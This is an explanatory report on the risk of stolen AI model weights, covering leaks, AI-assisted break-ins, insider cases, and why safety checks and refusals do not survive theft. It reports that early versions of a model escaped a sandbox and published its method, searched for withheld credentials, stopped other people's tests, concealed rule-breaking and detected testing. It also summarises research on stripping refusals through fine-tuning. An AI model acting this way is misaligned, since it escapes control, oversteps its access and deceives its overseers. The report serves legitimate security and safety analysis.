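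RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much AI could help attackers. OC3 attackers, such as criminal groups, score 4 or 5 on 13 methods. Ten of these rely mainly on hacking or online deception, and the other three are bribery, extortion and leaving infected devices for staff to find. A lone professional hacker scores 4 or 5 on only two of the ten, but would do so on all ten if AI gave them the online skills of a criminal group. States would gain less by this measure because they already score highly on most online methods.

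This calculation is hypothetical, and it leaves out the defenders, who can use AI to find and fix the same flaws. AI also helps less with the offline parts of a theft. A lone hacker with an excellent AI model still has no accomplice inside the company, and still has to get several terabytes out of its network unnoticed.

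## Has a leading model ever been stolen?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading AI model's weights as of December 2025. No case appears to have become public by early December 2026 either, though this is based on news reports, which are weaker evidence than a systematic review would be. Outsiders did break into leading AI companies in 2026, but the known cases involved accounts, business records and software.

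Two companies have lost control of model weights through what Cottier would call leaks rather than thefts. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are little evidence of whether a hacker could get past a developer's defences.

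### Two leaked models

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. OpenAI and Google had not released the weights of their newest models, but Meta let approved applicants download LLaMA's. It considered requests case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and licensed the models only for non-commercial use. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said these terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

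The restrictions lasted about a week. On March 3, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with each other, so there is no single server to shut down. The files were small by today's standards. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary laptop could store.

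Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and it kept its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a copy on copyright grounds. The page of the user who posted it went offline, but such requests can't remove copies on private computers. Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from popular sites is a real barrier for casual users but doesn't stop a motivated person from finding it elsewhere.

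The person who posted LLaMA was anonymous, so the source of the files isn't certain. Meta was sending copies to approved applicants at the time and mentioned no break-in in its statement. Most likely, an approved researcher passed on the files or someone got approval by deception.

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley blamed Meta for the spread of LLaMA, arguing in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known it would happen (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many people Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them from sharing the files, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They also reported that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They cited little evidence of actual harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and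 Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it that gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators were mainly concerned that criminals would later use LLaMA for spam and fraud.

In January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared online. Some users suspected that it came from Mistral, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. Mistral had hurriedly made the model for its first customers by retraining Llama 2, a later model that Meta had published openly.

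Although Mensch called Miqu an old model, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The leaked copy was "quantised", meaning it stored each weight less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to its recipient. A watermark may deter a customer's employee who fears being caught, but it doesn't stop people from running the model once it has leaked.

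Both leaks show roughly what could happen if a developer withholds a model from the public but lets a few partners run it on their own machines. A contract or licence can forbid the partners from sharing the weights, but one person who ignores it can publish them. Neither leak is a precedent for a hacker stealing a model that its developer has not shared with anyone.

### Two break-ins with the help of AI

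The first of the 2026 break-ins was at OpenAI. Three people from Hacktron, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to get in in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, gives more detail. In July, the Hacktron team found a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software OpenAI used for its community forum. By combining two serious flaws, the team got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through these into company software. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and said it had fixed the problems.

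The reported access was far from enough to reach the weights. An employee's ChatGPT account can contain sensitive work, and company software can show an intruder where to look next, but access to either does not include permission to read the servers that store a model. The case does show that a seemingly unimportant system, such as a public forum, can give an intruder a way into employees' accounts.

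Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said afterwards that anyone could do this to a company like OpenAI with tools costing $200 a month. That is probably an overstatement, because the Hacktron team were security professionals who knew what to look for. But they needed only three people and a few days, far less than the ten professionals and several months in RAND's description of a criminal group. This kind of drop in the effort required would make RAND's 2024 scores for weaker attackers too low.

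In October, a startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Its founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's former cost-cutting office. The agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Crónica Viva, a Peruvian outlet relaying The Washington Post, reports in *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

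Anthropic confirmed the break-in but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached only a limited set of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, and no weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and, as Abdullahi reports, of breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

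Anthropic has an interest in playing down a break-in, and outsiders can't check its records. Its statement about the weights is still believable, because Cathedral, a startup seeking attention for its work, would have had good reason to announce that it had reached them. But the salaries and private messages Cathedral did reach could help someone steal the weights later, by choosing an employee to bribe or writing a convincing message in a colleague's name. Anthropic says its monitoring caught part of the activity, which implies that it missed the rest, at least at first.

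Some exposures happen without an intruder. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes how Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. This was the code of an application that uses the model, so people who downloaded it still needed Anthropic's service, or another model, to use it.

### Two insider cases

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. Staff found the device around September 30, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

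Prosecutors say the engineer, who joined OpenAI in July 2025, had no authority to enter the room. They allege that the engineer came back on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device in the engineer's bag that day. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The allegations remain unproven, and the engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

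A microphone can't copy weights, but if the allegations are true, the recordings might have revealed research ideas, business plans or details of the company's security. The case is better evidence of the risk leading developers face from their own staff than of anyone being close to stealing a model.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During this period, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and later founded another. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two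 weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. Ding was arrested in March 2024.

The documents were about AI chip technology, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. They could have helped someone build the machines that train models, but that person would still have had to pay for the chips and do the training. The files were also much easier to move than weights. If each page held 3,000 characters of plain text, at one byte per character, the whole collection would take up

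2,000 pages × 3,000 bytes = 6 megabytes

A 2-terabyte model is more than 300,000 times as large as the documents Ding copied. Including diagrams would make the documents bigger, but not by enough to change the comparison much. His success in copying them is therefore weak evidence that an employee could copy a leading model the same way.

The case also shows how hard it can be to establish who is behind a theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and reports that the evidence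 didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four linked investment entities.

### How much does the lack of a known theft prove?

The lack of any publicly known case is good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it. Such a theft would become known within days, as both leaks did. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would also risk discovery, because users might recognise the model from its answers. Some people suspected that Miqu was Mistral's before the company had said anything.

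The lack of a known theft is much weaker evidence that no state has copied a model and used it in secret. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for more than a year. An intelligence agency would presumably be more careful than Ding, whose methods the judge found unimpressive, yet even he copied files for 11 months and was arrested 22 months after he started.

There may also be thefts we don't know about, because the known cases all came to light through someone's disclosure. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own break-ins, the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted them publicly, and prosecutors revealed the two insider cases by bringing charges. A spy who copies a model won't announce it, and prosecutors can only bring charges if they know about the theft and are willing to discuss it in court.

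A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. It could lose the trust of customers and investors, face lawsuits or attract new regulation. It may also want to watch the intruder before revealing what it knows, and a government may ask it to say nothing. But the theft would be hard to keep secret if many employees knew about it.

A government might also know about a theft before the company does. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified information about threats. An intelligence agency could learn of a theft by spying on the thief, and might not tell the company if doing so would expose its source.

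A simple calculation shows how little a short record can establish. Suppose there have been five developers worth robbing for four years, which makes 20 developer-years, and that each developer has the same independent chance of a theft every year. If that chance were 14%, and every theft became public, the probability of hearing of none would be

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 5%

An empty record therefore makes a yearly risk above 14% unlikely, but it is compatible with anything lower, and 14% a year would be a serious risk. If only half of all thefts became public, the same reasoning would rule out only risks above 28%. And if only one in ten did, there would still be a 12% chance of hearing of none even if someone had robbed every developer every year:

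(1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 12%

These numbers are invented and aren't evidence that thefts have happened. There may have been none, because models worth a state's effort have existed for only a few years, their files are large, and a rival can get some of the same abilities from open-weight models or by distillation. US agencies accuse several Chinese companies of distillation on a large scale. The calculation does show that the risk estimate depends mostly on the share of thefts that would become public, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies is well placed to judge that share for state attackers.

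## Why does a failed safety check not stop a stolen model from being used?

A developer uses a safety check to decide what to do with its own copy of a model. The check doesn't change the weights, and the decision doesn't bind anyone else who has them. If a company finds that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks and decides not to release it, someone who steals the weights still gets a model with that ability.

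### Why testing before release suits cars better than AI

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the general version of this argument. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and some of its own work had focused on the kind of pre-release testing whose limits the paper describes.

Cars, toys and medicines mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before they go on sale. METR argued that a powerful AI model is different because a company can endanger the public just by having it or using it internally. A thief might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended and even try to copy its own weights out of the company. METR compared developing such models with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone puts the results to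 use.

METR also pointed out that some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A developer that discovers a problem can take a model offline or tell its staff to stop using it, which ends the risk from those uses. But it can't end the risk of theft by stopping training, because the weights it has already produced can still be stolen.

METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, since it can prevent a lot of misuse by outside users. Its argument against relying on such tests is based on logic, and METR didn't estimate how likely theft is.

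### A withheld model that outsiders used anyway

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of a withheld model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release largely for this reason. The decision followed from test results, but Mythos didn't strictly fail a check. Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe remained low, and said its safety policy hadn't required it to withhold the model.

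Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. Anthropic then gave roughly 50 organisations access for defensive security work. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

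An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the unauthorized users, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly said it acted out of curiosity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

These people were using a service and didn't have the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. It couldn't have done that to someone running a copy. The incident is therefore a mild example of the problem. Anthropic had decided to restrict the model, but that didn't stop people who were willing to ignore the decision.

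### Theft after the check and theft before it

A developer that shelves a model will often want to keep the weights, to study what went wrong or to release an improved version later. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically over cyber concerns. A pause doesn't make the weights less useful to a thief. Until the model is released, a thief would also have abilities that nobody else outside the company could even pay to use.

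If someone steals a model before its developer has tested it, neither of them knows what it can do. The developer can still test its own copy of the same version, and could then warn the government or the makers of vulnerable software. But the thief already has the model, so the test result can't stop them from using it.

An early copy may also behave worse than the finished model. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might act against the company's interests. The reviewers found no sign of consistently harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that this review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work.

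In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Early versions also searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one to stop a particular test, it also shut down similar tests that other people were running. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training several times in response. It saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final model.

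Someone who had copied Mythos in late February would have had a version without these corrections. They might also have found a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic keeps free of safeguards so that testers can measure what the model can do.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a more extreme scenario, in which a state steals a very powerful model and deploys it before anyone has added proper safeguards, causing a widespread loss of control over the AI. The scenario is meant for government planning and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

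### What the model failed for

Some models fail safety checks because they are too good at something dangerous. A criminal who wants to hack a bank has no reason to avoid a model that scored high on hacking, and may want it because of that score.

Publishing such a result could therefore make theft more likely. Ladish and Heim pointed out in 2022 that a state decides whether to steal a model based on how valuable it believes the model to be. METR wanted developers to tell the public about dangerous abilities, but accepted that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. It compared the problem to newly found software flaws, which researchers often report privately before they publish the details. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the announcement of Mythos led to more attempts to steal it.

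Other models fail because they are unreliable or misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Hardly anyone wants a model that deletes the wrong files or lies about its work, so a thief who knows about the problem has a reason to leave the model alone. But the thief may not know. Early versions of Mythos broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. At that rate, a thief who tried the model 10,000 times would have less than a 10% chance of encountering even one case:

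1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To a thief who doesn't know about the problem, the model would seem to work very well. A thief who does know may still accept the risk. Anthropic kept using Mythos after the incidents because it judged that the benefits, especially for defensive security, outweighed risks it thought it could manage. A less careful holder might reach the same conclusion about a much worse model. The thief also wouldn't suffer all the harm from a mistake, since a model that gets out of control could hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft.

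### Why the thief may be less careful than the developer

Ladish and Heim worried about hacking mainly because it could give dangerous AI to a less cautious actor. Bengio and colleagues say one reason a thief might be less cautious is that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage AI companies to deploy models safely. A criminal group, for example, has no customers to reassure and is already breaking the law, whereas a company that releases a harmful model may lose customers, face lawsuits and attract new regulation.

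This is less true of a company or a state. Either could suffer if the theft became known, so it has a reason to use the model discreetly. But discreet use can still be dangerous. A state that used a stolen model only to hack its rivals would have good reason to hide this, and might take no precautions against the model misbehaving.

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, added that there is "quite a bit of a selection effect" among those willing to steal a model. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose ten groups are able to steal a model. Two of them are reckless, and each of these has a 50% chance of trying. The other eight are careful, and each has a 5% chance. On average there will be

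2 × 0.5 = 1 attempt by a reckless group
8 × 0.05 = 0.4 attempts by a careful group

Reckless groups then make about 71% of the attempts (1 ÷ 1.4), although they are only 20% of the groups. The effect disappears if careful and reckless groups are equally willing to steal, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

Ladish also pointed out that many plans for controlling very advanced AI rely on a patient developer, such as OpenAI's plan to have human-level AI systems do safety research. Those systems could also research how to make AI more powerful. Ladish doubted that someone who had stolen them under pressure would follow the developer's precautions, and feared that the thief would instead race to build an even larger model.

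### A worked example

Suppose a model fails its safety check and its developer never deploys it. There is a 10% chance each year that someone steals it, and an 80% chance that a thief uses it. These numbers are invented. The yearly risk that someone steals and uses the model is

0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

If the risk is the same and independent each year, then over two years it comes to

1 − (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 15%

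If release would have made misuse almost certain, the failed check cut the yearly risk from nearly 100% to 8% by leading the developer to withhold the model. Better testing can't reduce the risk further, because withholding the model is already the safest deployment decision a test could lead to. To lower the remaining risk, the developer has to make theft less likely or stop storing the model. The table shows the effect of a few changes, assuming that the risk of theft is spread evenly over the year.

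| Change | Chance of theft in the first year | Chance that the thief uses the model | Risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| The developer's tests become perfect | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Better security halves the chance of theft | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| The developer deletes every copy after three months | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |

The 8% is the chance that a thief uses the model, not a measure of how much harm would follow. A thief might use it only to write software. The 8% also depends entirely on the two numbers used to calculate it. If the yearly chance of theft were 0.1%, the risk of use would be less than 0.1%, and the developer might reasonably worry about other things.

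### Several holders

Gekker and colleagues warn that someone who steals the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model widely. It would then be practically impossible to trace all the copies, according to *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

If three people or groups have the model, and each independently has only a 30% chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. With ten holders, it would be about 97%.

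*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem arises even when everyone wants what is best for all. In the paper's model, several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each makes some error in judging whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

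The effect can be large even in small groups. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should share what they know, or at least be more reluctant to act alone when more people could act. This advice would be little help with a stolen model, because the holders may not know of each other, and some may want to do the harm that a more careful person would try to avoid.

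The calculation assumes that the holders decide independently, but they may all read the same warning or fear the same police force. If they would always make the same decision, the chance would stay at 30%. The true figure for three such holders is probably between 30% and 66%.

### Could the developer delete the model?

After a model fails a safety check, its developer may withhold it, and some companies' policies also require stronger security. Stronger security lowers the chance of later theft, but it does not affect a copy that someone has already taken.

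A shelved model still needs protection from theft. Deleting it is more thorough, because nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. Under the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, a developer should protect a model against unauthorised copying until it has publicly released or securely deleted it, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

A developer has to find every copy of a model to delete it. If every copy is encrypted, the developer can destroy the keys instead, which makes the files unreadable. Neither method works on a forgotten, unencrypted copy.

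A developer may also be reluctant to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Deleting it would end the chance to fix the model, study its faults or use it for something beneficial. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos, its partners couldn't have used the model to find flaws in their software. Bengio and colleagues summarise what 12 developers plan to do about dangerous results under their safety policies, including adding safeguards, not releasing the model and halting development. The summary doesn't list deletion, but it is brief and the full policies may provide for it.

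A developer will also delete a model only if the check reveals the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough for its overall findings to remain reasonably reliable.

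Deleting the shelved model is still the best solution. In the worked example, it reduces the first year's risk from 8% to 2% and removes the risk in later years. Deletion helps least when a model is stolen before anyone has tested it.

### Would a thief test the model?

A thief who doesn't trust a stolen model can test it. Some of the tests developers use are public, including Petri, an open-source set of behavioural tests that Anthropic used to compare Mythos with other companies' models. A state with its own AI researchers could do much more.

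Thorough testing takes a lot of work, though. Anthropic's study of how Mythos behaves took many hundreds of hours of experts' time, and the company could also draw on records of the model's training and weeks of use by its own staff. A thief in a hurry might run a quicker check, more like Anthropic's 24-hour review, which missed the worst problems.

Testing by the thief would mainly protect the thief and others from a model that misbehaves. If the results led half of the thieves who would have used the model to give up, the chance of use in the worked example would fall from 80% to 40%, and the yearly risk from 8% to 4%. But the developer can't make a thief run tests or act on the results, and finding a dangerous ability would encourage a thief who was looking for one.

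### Would a state be more careful?

Governments also have reasons to be cautious. An AI system could damage their own networks, and they might suspect that a foreign model contains hidden instructions. In 2025, China published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and suggests countermeasures. But the framework is only guidance, and it doesn't show how an intelligence agency would treat a stolen model.

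This objection also has some historical support. Ladish and Heim cited the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a case where security failed despite enormous stakes. Soviet spies obtained some of its secrets, but the Soviet Union never used a nuclear weapon in war. A government willing to steal a dangerous technology may still be very careful about using it.

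Fear of retaliation is more likely to stop states from launching obvious attacks than from using a stolen model. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, and the victim could retaliate, but a state can use a model for hacking or spying every day without anyone knowing. A state with good intentions can also lose control of a misaligned model, because avoiding that takes time and expertise as well as restraint. A government that fears its rivals are about to overtake it may feel that it can't spare the time.

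*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI in the United States, treats theft by a well-resourced actor, such as a foreign state, as the most worrying possibility. Its main concern is America's lead in AI, which isn't the same as everyone's safety. Even if the state that stole the model used it carefully, someone could steal or leak its copy. The CFG article points out that a national attack on an AI company could have global effects if the model leaked widely.

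### Does the thief have the skill to use it?

Running stolen weights takes computing power and some technical knowledge. Many people lack these, but few of them could steal a leading model anyway. A state agency that can get past a developer's defences will usually be able to run the model too. An employee who copies the files might not be able to run the model, but could sell or publish it. After someone posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, other people could run it whether or not the person who posted it could.

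A thief also needs enough skill to do harm with the model's help, and how much depends on the type of harm. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhDs used Mythos to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Even with the model's help, all their plans had critical flaws, while experts in the field could consistently produce largely feasible ones.

With hacking, by contrast, The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find serious software flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks the next morning. A thief's lack of skill is therefore a fairly good reason to worry less about biological weapons, at least with Mythos, but not about cyberattacks.

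### Checking before there is anything to steal

METR wanted developers to act earlier by forecasting what a model would be able to do, not building models they couldn't handle safely, and securing their weights before developing more powerful models. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before letting staff use a model widely. *Certified Safe* goes further and proposes requiring developers to get government approval before they start training, so that a rejected model would have no weights to steal.

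A decision made before training has to rely on a forecast, and new models can surprise their developers. Anthropic did not see early signs that Mythos would be very capable until training was under way. The finished model improved on its predecessors by more than the previous trend suggested, so a regulator relying on that trend would have underestimated the model.

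## If a model passed its checks, do its safeguards survive theft?

A model can pass its safety checks in two ways. Its developer may find that it can't give serious help with the dangers tested for, or that it can, but safeguards lower the risk enough for release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows both. Google treats a model that reaches none of its danger thresholds as an acceptable risk, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google may still release it after judging that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable and that the weights are secure enough.

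If a model passed its checks because it lacked a dangerous ability, the result mostly still applies to a stolen copy, although the thief may be able to add the ability. If it passed because of its safeguards, the result holds only while those safeguards work. In 2025, companies released some models with extra safeguards against biological misuse after worrying test results. If someone steals one of these models and removes the extra safeguards, those worrying results apply to the stolen copy.

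### Where the safeguards are

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the model's use. Sorting them by location in a similar way shows which ones a thief would take along with the weights.

| Where the safeguard is | Examples | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Filters on questions and answers, monitoring, account bans, staged access | It stays with the developer |
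| In the model's trained behaviour | Refusing dangerous requests | It comes with the copy, but further training can remove it |
| In what the model never learned | Leaving texts on dangerous subjects out of the training data | It comes with the copy, and the thief has to supply the missing knowledge |

A filter is often a separate, smaller model that reads the questions and answers as they pass through the service. A thief who copied the filter too could leave it switched off. Theft also ends staged access, because someone with the weights of a restricted model like Mythos could give them to anyone.

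The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reported in 2025 that developers relied more on protections applied after deployment than on experimental ways of limiting what a model knows. Developers could put those protections in place and assess them more reliably. That is sensible when people can use a model only through a service, but theft removes some of the protections developers trust most.

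### How easily refusals come off

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still contain the information needed to answer it. Refusal training changes how the model responds to such requests but mostly leaves that information in place, so further fine-tuning can reverse the change.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes three research teams that, in 2023, fine-tuned models in ways that removed or weakened their safeguards. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 in computing. Another did the same to other models with only about 100 examples. The third found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so people can damage this safeguard without meaning to.

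In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

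The team then trained the model, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology. On one set of long biology questions, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. Part of this gain came from new ability and part from the model no longer refusing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

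*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attempt counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93 in a smaller trial. Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful-looking version of one model answered 18% of the general test questions correctly, down from 59%. A careless thief could therefore end up with a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much help.

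How much a thief gains by removing refusals also depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complied with by its accuracy on mostly harmless questions about related subjects. They made this estimate for Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, before and after removing the safeguards. The difference, which they call the safety gap, grew with model size.

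Suppose, for example, that two models each comply with 4% of dangerous requests, and that removing their refusals raises this to 96%. The smaller model answers 40% of the related questions correctly, and the larger one 80%.

Smaller model: 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6% before, 0.96 × 0.40 ≈ 38% after
Larger model: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% before, 0.96 × 0.80 ≈ 77% after

The models' scores differ by less than 2 percentage points with their refusals in place, but by 38 points without them. Tests of the guarded versions would therefore show little about how much more a thief could get from the larger model. The measure is crude, though, because answering multiple-choice questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

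### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards "tamper-resistant", or hard to remove by changing the model. Some simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training to train the model to withstand it. Papers introducing these methods often report that the safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. But a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

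One of the best-known methods, TAR, reduced the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model by 0.12 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. But it also damaged the model so much that few companies would sell it. Before any tampering, the protected version answered about 18% of the general test questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of the lost points came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

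Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including their own version of TAR, to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence the team had tuned for this attack, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its service, since a customer may have to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, but a thief with the files doesn't have to hide them.

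### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data, by contrast, is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this protection lasts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full collection of text, and the others from versions without documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

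The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models with questions on subjects close to weapons knowledge but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a version of the test that didn't let them compare the possible answers. They showed no overall loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

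The team then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't supply the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the protections that the team had added after pre-training for comparison.

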